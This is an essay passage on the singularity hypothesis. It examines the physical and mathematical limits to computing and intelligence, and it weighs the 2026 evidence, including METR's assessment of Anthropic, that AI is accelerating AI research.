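Clarke says that distinguished scientists also laughed at spaceflight decades after its pioneers had worked out the equations. In January 1920 a *New York Times* editorial mocked the rocket engineer Robert Goddard for thinking that a rocket could work in a vacuum. The editorial claimed that the rocket would have nothing to push against, but a rocket pushes against its own exhaust. The paper printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

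Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, is Clarke's example of a failure of imagination. In September 1933 Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method physicists then used, which was to fire particles at atoms. So few of the particles hit a nucleus that the process used more energy than it released. But in late 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium, and physicists soon found that each split released neutrons that could split further atoms, so they no longer had to hit each nucleus with a fired particle. Scientists in Chicago started the first chain reaction in December 1942.

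The philosopher Auguste Comte made the same kind of mistake in 1835, when he wrote that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars, presumably because he thought they would need samples. Within a generation, scientists were using starlight to identify the elements in stars.

From cases like these, Clarke derived his "first law", which says that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, he is very probably wrong. Clarke chose the cases because the scientists were wrong, so they can't support that conclusion. The French Academy of Sciences was right about all four problems it dismissed in 1775, though that story is rarely told. It announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines, or attempts to trisect an angle, double a cube or square a circle with ruler and compass. It had an argument from mechanics against the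 machines, but no proof that the geometric constructions were impossible. It dismissed those mainly because decades of submissions had been worthless. Mathematicians later proved all three constructions impossible, the last in 1882.

So a long record of failure is some evidence, particularly when many people have tried hard and in many different ways. An argument that covers every possible method is much stronger. Conservation of energy applies to any machine, whatever its design, whereas Rutherford's objection applied only to firing particles at atoms and Newcomb's only to the engines and materials he considered. (Arguments that machines can never match human intelligence need the same check.)

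### "Nothing forbids it, so it will come"

The opposite mistake is to treat whatever physics allows as inevitable. A review of Kaku's book, Times Higher Education's *Book of the week*, quotes the novelist T. H. White's line that "everything not forbidden is compulsory". Particle physicists use the phrase to describe a real pattern, which is that if no law forbids a particle from decaying in a certain way, some particles generally do. But those decays happen spontaneously, and physicists have vast numbers of particles to watch. Physics also allows a bridge across the Atlantic, but somebody would have to want it and pay for it.

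Clarke's own predictions are a good test, because he knew the physics and had plenty of imagination. Around 1970, he described the world of 2001 in a Caltech magazine. He did not claim to know which of his possible futures would come true, but he expected ultra-intelligent machines "probably" by that year. He also expected households to have a machine that would cook a month's supply of dehydrated meals, and thought that within a few decades people could breed chimpanzee-like animals intelligent enough to work as servants. None of this had happened by 2001, although it would not have broken any law of nature.

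Clarke did much better on communications. He predicted flat-rate telephone calls, a global electronic library and people who worked without leaving home. Some of his dates were too early. For example, he expected homes to have a console with a screen, camera and keyboard within ten years. The pattern fits Kelly's distinction between technologies that handle information and those that don't. All of Clarke's forecasts were consistent with physics, so he could not have used physics to tell which would succeed.

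Even a correct design can go unbuilt for a very long time. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer that could have carried out any calculation step by step. People didn't build general-purpose computers until the 1940s, when they used electronics. Clarke thought that the engineering of Babbage's day wasn't precise enough. But in 1991 the Science Museum in London completed one of Babbage's simpler calculating machines, using parts no more precise than Victorian workshops could have made, and it worked. This suggests that a lack of money and patience also held Babbage back. In 1842 the Astronomer Royal told the government that Babbage's work was worthless, and the government stopped paying for it.

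Only four years passed between the splitting of uranium and a working nuclear reactor. Clarke thought that without the pressure of war the work might have taken most of a century, about as long as the computer did.

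## How far computing and AI are from proven limits

Babbage's computer was physically possible but took a century to arrive, and a singularity could also be possible but very slow to arrive. Physical law rules out infinite machine intelligence, but some versions of the singularity hypothesis require only a large, rapid rise in intelligence. Those versions depend on how much computers and AI can still improve.

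### The energy needed to erase a bit

Landauer's bound, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961, is the least energy a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information. It equals

*kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains where the bound comes from. The basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one. So when a computer resets a bit to 0 regardless of its old value, the information about that value must go somewhere, and if it goes into the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat. Ordinary logic operations often lose information too. An AND gate takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of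 three inputs. A NOT gate, which swaps 0 and 1, loses no information, so in principle it need not produce any heat.

In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation using only steps that lose no information. It keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards to clear its memory. Landauer's bound therefore applies only to computers that discard information, which include practically all of those in use. Reversible computers like Bennett's, however, waste less energy only if they run more slowly.

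A fast logic gate of 2023 uses 6.5 × 10^−16 joules per switching event, according to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026). That is about 230,000 times Landauer's bound, so the gate's efficiency could double about 18 times before reaching it.

Whole chips are further from the limit. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts and is rated at about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second. In the table, each bit of a result counts as one operation for the B200 and for El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer of 2025.

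| Device | Energy per operation (joules) | Multiple of Landauer's bound | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small transistor | 3.2 × 10^−17 | 11,000 | 13 |
| Fast logic gate (2023) | 6.5 × 10^−16 | 230,000 | 18 |
| Practical circuit with its wiring | 3 × 10^−15 | 1 million | 20 |
| B200 AI chip | 2.8 × 10^−14 | 10 million | 23 |
| El Capitan, whole machine | 2.6 × 10^−13 | 90 million | 26 |

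(The last two rows overstate the distance somewhat, because one multiplication involves many internal steps that this method doesn't count.)

According to Gurses, the energy used per logic operation has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since 1950. That is about 39 doublings of efficiency, or one every 22 to 23 months. At that pace, logic gates would reach Landauer's bound in the late 2050s.

Computers probably won't reach this limit, because random heat would keep flipping bits held in place by so little energy. A hundredfold safety margin would use up nearly seven of the remaining 18 doublings. Cooling the computer lowers the limit, but on Earth a refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the cooling saved. Engineers may also stop well before the limit, as they did with crewed spacecraft, which stopped getting faster almost 15 doublings short of the speed of light.

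### Chips and power stations

Gains in the energy efficiency of basic circuits had already slowed while the circuits were still far from Landauer's bound. In figures that Gurses collects, adding two 32-bit numbers took about 3 × 10^−15 joules per bit on the 45-nanometre chips of around 2008, and 0.9 × 10^−15 joules on the 7-nanometre chips of about ten years later. Efficiency therefore doubled less than twice in a decade, compared with five times at the average rate since 1950. But smaller parts account for only about five of the 11.7 powers of ten gained since 1950. Engineers achieved the rest in other ways, so progress could continue even if miniaturization ended.

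Electricity could become a limit even sooner. Data centres used an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025. Including the energy lost in power stations, that was about 0.7 percent of the world's energy supply, so their share could double only about seven times before reaching 100 percent.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, report that electricity demand from data centres, which they treat as AI's demand, has grown by about 15 percent a year over the past five years, while total electricity use has grown by about 3 percent a year. They expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, although the growth rates they quote give a date closer to 2060.

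Exponential growth in energy use also has physical limits. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 8,600 times as much energy as people use, so energy use could double about 13 times before reaching that amount. Fusion reactors could supply more, but all the energy they produced would end up as heat. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that this heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, also after 13 or 14 doublings. Thirteen doublings would take a little over 400 years at the average growth rate since 1964, about 2 percent a year, and 60 years at 15 percent a year.

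The speed of light would eventually limit the growth of a civilization that spread to other stars. To keep its energy use growing by 2 percent a year, it would have to expand its radius by about two-thirds of a percent a year. Once the radius reached 150 light years, the edge would have to move at light speed. After that, the civilization's energy supply could grow no faster than the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential.

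These limits still leave a lot of room for growth. If the efficiency of AI chips doubled 23 times and data centres' energy use doubled seven times, to equal all the energy people now produce, the world would have about a billion times as much AI computing as in 2025. This would not break Landauer's bound or need any new source of energy.

### What a kilogram of matter could compute

Lloyd asked how fast a computer could run if its designers had complete control over its matter. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one state into another that is clearly distinguishable from it, and the minimum is shorter when the system has more energy. A computer with energy *E* can therefore perform at most

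2*E* / *πħ*

operations per second, where *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. Dividing the energy among more logic gates doesn't raise the total, because each gate then runs proportionally slower.

A one-kilogram computer has an energy of *mc*², or 9 × 10^16 joules, which limits it to about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. To reach that limit, it would have to convert all its mass into energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Lloyd calculates that removing its errors alone would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun. He doesn't suggest that anyone could build it. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits from gravity that are a thousand times lower for operations done in parallel and a billion times lower for operations done one after another.

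Lloyd's more modest computer stores one bit on each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter. It could perform about 10^40 operations per second, nearly 80 doublings more than a B200. But computers that erase bits would reach Landauer's bound long before Lloyd's. If each of those 10^40 operations erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, about 1.5 million times the world's energy supply.

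The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a computer can work together. A chip that runs at 3 gigahertz completes a cycle in a third of a nanosecond, and light travels only 10 centimetres in that time. Electrical signals in a chip travel more slowly than that. At 300 gigahertz, light would travel one millimetre per cycle, so designers of faster chips must either shrink the computer or let its parts work separately for many cycles. In Lloyd's one-litre computer, a typical bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed from one side to the other. This delay limits calculations in which each step needs the result of the last, but not work that divides into independent pieces.

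Signal delay also limits brains, whose signals travel much more slowly than light. A signal in a fast nerve travels at about 100 metres per second and takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so light speed would not prevent a computer the size of a small country from coordinating its parts as quickly as a brain does.

### Ceilings on intelligence

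More computing power does not guarantee more intelligence, and Ord lists several limits that an AI might reach. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game whose rules favoured its opponent, and it couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead. For example, if the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

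The supply of energy and matter sets another limit. An AI that used a whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one that used a single star, but it would be a very long time before anyone could build it, because the Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy and the others are light years away.

The other limits Ord describes, on chips, neural networks and training data, are less firm than these because new inventions could raise them. Training data is incomplete partly because much of what people know is hard to put into words, and written records often leave out context.

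Ord criticizes discussions that assume an intelligence explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence and produce an all-knowing or perfectly rational machine. An explosion might stop far below those limits, and explosions that started from different systems might stop at different levels. But nobody has worked out how high any of these ceilings on intelligence is, so the list gives no reason to expect a stop near the human level.

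### Attempts to prove that machines can't match people

If computers could never match human intelligence, the argument for an intelligence explosion would fail at its first step. The philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to prove in 1961 that they can't, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument from 1989. Both relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent set of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that the rules can't prove. The statement amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". Lucas reasoned that a computer follows formal rules, so there is some such statement that it can't prove, while a person who understands Gödel's argument can see that the statement is true. He concluded that the person can do something the computer can't.

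Most logicians reject this argument. Gödel proved that the statement is true *if* the rules are consistent, and a computer can prove that too. To do more than the computer, the person would have to know that the rules are consistent, and that would be hard to know about rules complicated enough to reproduce a human mathematician. People also contradict themselves, so their reasoning may not be consistent. Even if Lucas were right, a machine would not need this ability to design better chips.

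*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) surveys many other theorems. Several limit how well people could predict, explain or contain an AI rather than what it could achieve. Others are "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. But the problems people want to solve are not a random sample of all possible problems, so some methods can still work much better in practice.

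A newer attempt concerns machine learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of what people do in different situations. The engineer has perfect data and can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. The AI only has to match human behaviour slightly better than chance. They argue that the task is still intractable, meaning the resources it requires become astronomical as the situations get more complex.

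They prove this by contradiction, starting from a problem that computer scientists already considered intractable. The problem is to decide from data samples whether a short program could predict the outputs perfectly or whether no short program could do noticeably better than guessing. With a fast learning method, the engineer could train a program on the samples and check whether it did better than guessing. That would solve the intractable problem, so no such method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys" that seem human-like only until someone tests them carefully.

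Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the impossibility proof is about a different task. It requires the learning method to work on *any* source of data that a computer can sample efficiently, whereas human behaviour is one highly structured source. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. If the proof were sound, the same steps would show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known test collection, which they have done since 2012. The steps would even show that computers can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

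Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as published. The proof then shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. He doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible, and he considers how someone might repair the proof. One idea is to use procedures that people can follow but whose results nobody could learn to predict without a key, such as encrypting a message. But an AI's failure to guess a secret key would tell us little about its intelligence. A repair would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and it would have to deal with learning methods whose built-in assumptions suit that behaviour, as some neural networks suit images. Even a repaired proof would apply only to imitating people, and a machine could be better than people at AI research without behaving like them.

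### Problems that stay hard

Walsh argues that some problems will limit even a superhuman machine. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and for many problems the work appears to grow too fast for better hardware to help much. If the work doubles every time a delivery company adds a city to its route, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more cities in the same time.

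Other problems are undecidable, which means that no procedure can solve every case. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a standard system of logic, whether it has a proof. Klainerman notes that AI can make the search for a proof much more efficient but can't remove this limit.

Walsh acknowledges that much of the theory concerns worst cases, and that heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work, are often good enough for AI. He still argues that heuristics have limits too, so no machine will solve some problems well, even approximately.

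Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that complexity would make AI weak only if several doubtful assumptions all held. Important problems would have to be as hard as the worst cases, and people would have to need exact answers. A better machine would also have to manage only slightly larger problems and gain only slightly from solving them. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard hard problem, but researchers have found the best route for one case with 85,900 cities. By 2007 they also had a route through 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible. Chess and Go are hard in the same theoretical sense, and computers play both far better than people.

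Human brains face the same mathematical limits as computers. Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots could take over the world without solving every hard problem efficiently. They would only need better heuristics than those humans evolved. This seems right, so Walsh's argument limits what any mind can do but doesn't show that this limit is near human ability.

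Some of the limits are also only conjectures. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the work needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *Podcast about the Topic* that OpenAI refuted it in autumn 2026. But OpenAI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which supports Walsh's claim about heuristics. It implies that for many problems no efficient method can guarantee an approximation better than a known threshold, assuming that P differs from NP (that is, some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve).

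### What a real lower bound rules out

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP differs from VNP, which Aaronson discussed in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs settled a question from the late 1970s about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both combine products that take one number from each row and column. The determinant subtracts some of these products, while the permanent adds them all.

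That small difference greatly changes the work involved. A table with 30 rows and 30 columns has about 2.7 × 10^32 such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant in fewer than 30,000 steps, while the best known general method for the permanent takes about 30 billion.

VP ≠ VNP means that no comparable shortcut for the permanent exists. If a method uses only additions and multiplications and works for every table, the number of steps must eventually grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size, no matter who or what invented the method. An earlier AI-generated result, which Aaronson praises in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, had established only that an *n*-by-*n* table needs on the order of *n*² log log *n* operations, hardly more than it takes to read the table.

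The theorem still leaves many ways around the difficulty. An ordinary computer can do 30 billion steps in a few minutes, which is enough for small tables. If none of the numbers is negative, a randomized method can approximate the permanent efficiently. Some special kinds of table have shortcuts, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that use operations other than adding and multiplying. It also doesn't settle whether P differs from NP. Nobody has proved a comparable lower bound for designing a better AI, and it is hard to see how anyone could without first defining that task as precisely as the permanent is defined.

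### Can a computer do anything new?

Baird also rejected the singularity because he thought technology can advance only as far as human brains can take it. "A computer can't do anything new," he wrote in 2013, because it only does faster what a person could do with pencil and paper. A sufficiently patient person could indeed carry out any computer's steps by hand, but those steps can still lead to something nobody knew before.

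AI's mathematical results in 2026 show that AI systems can go beyond what people program into them. About 10,000 AI agents worked together on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and on 6 October the company released hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts. People designed the systems and chose many of the problems, but they could not have programmed in the proofs, because nobody had them. According to Quantum Frontiers' *Lunch with Horace Walpole*, the mathematician Terence Tao described the change as a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance.

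Klainerman defends a narrower version of Baird's claim. He argues that AI has solved problems people had already stated, using concepts they had already developed, which does not show that it can invent new concepts. An AI learns by improving its score on some objective, and he asks what objective would have led to calculus or quantum mechanics. He also contrasts the nineteenth-century mathematicians Niels Abel and Évariste Galois. Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves fifth-degree equations, and Galois used the symmetries of the solutions to explain why. Galois's theory transformed algebra, while mathematicians largely forgot Abel's proof.

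By that comparison, AI's work so far may be more like Abel's. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would also propose new conjectures and useful definitions. Klainerman considers that prediction irresponsible. His narrower claim may be true, but it supports less of Baird's argument than it seems to. Much of engineering consists of clearly stated problems whose solutions a computer can test, such as making a circuit use less energy. A machine could make a lot of progress on these without inventing a new branch of mathematics.

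Known limits therefore rule out infinite growth but still allow a long and rapid rise. A billionfold increase in AI computing takes about thirty doublings. That would take sixty years if computing doubled every two years, and five years if it doubled every two months.

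## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Whether those thirty doublings would take decades or a few years depends partly on how much AI helps to build better AI. The most detailed measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, the evaluation organization that developed the time horizon, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding covers only well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal that someone can score.

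AI progress can speed up without continuing to accelerate. If it does keep accelerating, the reason may be that companies keep buying more chips. An intelligence explosion from software alone requires each improvement in AI to lead to another at least as large while the supply of chips stays fixed. There is good evidence that progress has become faster, but much weaker evidence that it keeps accelerating or that software improvements can sustain themselves without more chips.

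### Twice as fast at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI use and the computing power used to train models. Its main published measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, an index that combines many AI benchmarks.

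METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that the speed-up was about a factor of 2, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, with no lasting change in speed. The internal models make that explanation hard to defend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump fitted well if the line after it was also 1.63 times as steep as the line before. On that reading, progress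 still sped up, but part of the year's gain came from one unusually large step.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The public evidence that progress has sped up is therefore stronger than the public evidence that AI is the cause.

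Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when it observes *or expects* progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

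On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's measurement. Whether the true figure is above or below 2 also matters little, because nobody can measure it precisely enough to tell 1.9 from 2.1.

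### A late copy of an earlier speed-up?

AI progress had sped up once before, when AI could do little AI research. Epoch AI, the research group behind the ECI, found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the previous two years. That was roughly when developers began to use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

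The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment page begun in 2024, that Anthropic's speed-up may be a delayed version of OpenAI's. The acceleration of 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their scores also began to rise about twice as fast. Each company's rate of improvement has doubled once, and nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to help from AI.

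This explanation is serious because it accounts for the public scores without any feedback loop. It also fits METR's lower figure for all developers combined, since the other developers would have sped up earlier. METR partly agrees about late 2025, but it thinks AI's help is the main reason progress has *stayed* fast since then. Its evidence for this is redacted.

OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, which provides some evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining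 loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

So something other than reinforcement learning sped up at OpenAI in 2026. AI systems may have helped find better training methods, but a larger training run or better data would also lower the loss, so the cause can't be identified from the loss. OpenAI also measured the loss on code from its own codebase, which may not represent text in general, and the steeper line covers less than a year.

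### How much faster the researchers work

AI could speed up research by making each researcher more productive. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, the company's developers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents arrived. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March survey of 130 employees, the median answer was that the model Mythos Preview quadrupled their output, though Anthropic thought the true figure was a little lower.

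Eight times as much code would produce less than eight times as much research, even if every line were as useful as before. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and research output rises with the square root of the amount of code when everything else stays the same. Eight times as much code would then multiply research output by √8, or about 2.8.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced developers worked on tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer with it. The tools have improved a lot since then. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who did take part were probably the ones AI helped less, so METR considers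 the later results only very weak evidence. METR (2026) also reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, estimates the researchers' gain by working backwards from the doubling of progress. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms had to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms used to account for half of all progress, they now have to improve three times as fast as before. If they accounted for two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast.

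Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that computing power matters as much as labour, so progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. It would be as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed outside the company.

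Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure of ten, but neither number is a measurement. The staff may be overestimating, as METR's programmers did. Cotra's figure depends on the square root, and a much smaller gain would be enough if labour mattered more than experiments.

### Time horizons and real research

Outsiders have mostly tracked AI's ability to do research using METR's time horizon. This is usually given as the task length at which an AI has a 50 percent chance of success, where length means the time the task takes skilled people. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to AI success rates on computer tasks of different lengths, mostly in software. From 2019 to early 2025, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months. The horizon does not measure how long the AI works, since an AI may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

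An AI that fails half the time is not reliable enough for most jobs, and its horizon at a higher success rate can be far shorter. If the odds of success halved whenever a task's length doubled, an AI with a 50 percent horizon of 100 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of 25 hours and a 99 percent horizon of about one hour.

The measure stops being valid when an AI can do nearly all the tasks, because the 50 percent point then depends on a few failures. With the same assumption about the odds, an AI's horizon is 72 hours if it succeeds at 90 percent of eight-hour tasks, 152 hours at 95 percent, and 392 hours at 98 percent. In a set of 20 such tasks, the difference between 90 and 95 percent is one task. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, and warned that the tasks were nearly too easy for the model.

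METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to pay people to spend weeks on each one to find out how long it takes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A sudden rise in the time horizon today could therefore reflect real acceleration or a lack of hard enough tasks in the test.

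Well-specified tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, though they score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

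The models in Epoch AI's test reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These weaknesses fit Walsh's distinction between doing a task and improving at it, because choosing what to try next is a large part of research. They also fit METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". But scores of 65 and 82 percent are high enough for a model to be very useful to someone who checks its work.

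### Sixty years without an explosion

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi argued that no example of the process Good described had appeared in the sixty years since his essay. Experiments in self-improvement had produced modest gains for a round or two and then levelled off, and humans had devised every major new design. Spending on AI research and development had grown from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6.

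The MMLU figures prove little, because scores can't exceed 100 percent and the best models were already around 90. El Louadi's other graph shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sign of acceleration. He calls it an observed trajectory, but he calculated it from the growth of training compute and a formula in which loss falls steadily as compute grows. This method would have produced a smooth line regardless of what AI systems were doing. A year later, OpenAI published measurements of loss that showed a bend.

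The sixty years are also much weaker evidence than they seem, because Good's argument concerns machines at least as good as people at designing machines. For nearly all of that time, no machine could do any useful AI research, and the first clear cases of it were recent and small. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on its Gemini models, had found a way to cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

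El Louadi's claim that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement without people still holds, but his broader claim that the hypothesis had no empirical support is out of date. If METR is right about the cause, AI's help has nearly doubled the speed of progress at a leading company. This is consistent with the early part of Good's process, but also with a large, one-off gain in productivity.

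### Has the acceleration continued?

Telling a one-off gain from growth that keeps accelerating requires seeing whether the speed rises again. According to dprkay, METR's recent trend is about 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 before October 2025. Another year at 29 would make the increase a one-off gain, while a further rise to 55 would be the start of growth that keeps accelerating. METR's published estimate compares only two periods, so it can't distinguish these cases, and neither can the two lines through OpenAI's losses.

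Cotra thinks that continued acceleration is a reasonable default. Better AI would speed up researchers more, which would lead to better AI sooner, and a naive extrapolation of this process implies superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the extrapolation assumes that the gains compound, which is the point in dispute. Establishing the first doubling of speed took about a year of scores, and the range was still 1.5 to 2.8, so it may not be clear before late 2027 whether the gains compound.

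Measures of the whole industry can also appear to accelerate when no company does, just as the average of two technologies can accelerate when neither one does. In spring 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had multiplied by 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and was on course to multiply by 8 in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The total sped up mainly because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, had come to account for a larger share of it.

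### Whether computing power limits research

In the 2025 paper on computing bottlenecks discussed earlier, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a company can easily swap researchers for chips, it should use many more chips per researcher when researchers' pay rises relative to the price of computing. The strength of this response is called the elasticity of substitution.

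The table shows how much research a company could do with a fixed stock of chips, compared with today, on the assumption that researchers and chips start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 330 |

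Adding researchers can increase research only up to a limit when the elasticity is below 1, but there is no limit when it is above 1. In the second row, the limit is twice today's research.

Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of about 2.6 with their first model and about zero with their second. The second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, so the same chips allow fewer of them each year. The two results are at opposite ends of the table, and four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between them.

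The speed-up at Anthropic provides some newer evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the strictest bottleneck views must be wrong if extra labour from AI doubled the pace of research without faster growth in computing. On the view in the table's first row, ten times as many researchers would have achieved nothing. But Davidson says a bottleneck could still appear a bit later, and considers this the most plausible version of the objection. An elasticity of 0.7, for example, would let research double a few times before reaching the ceiling.

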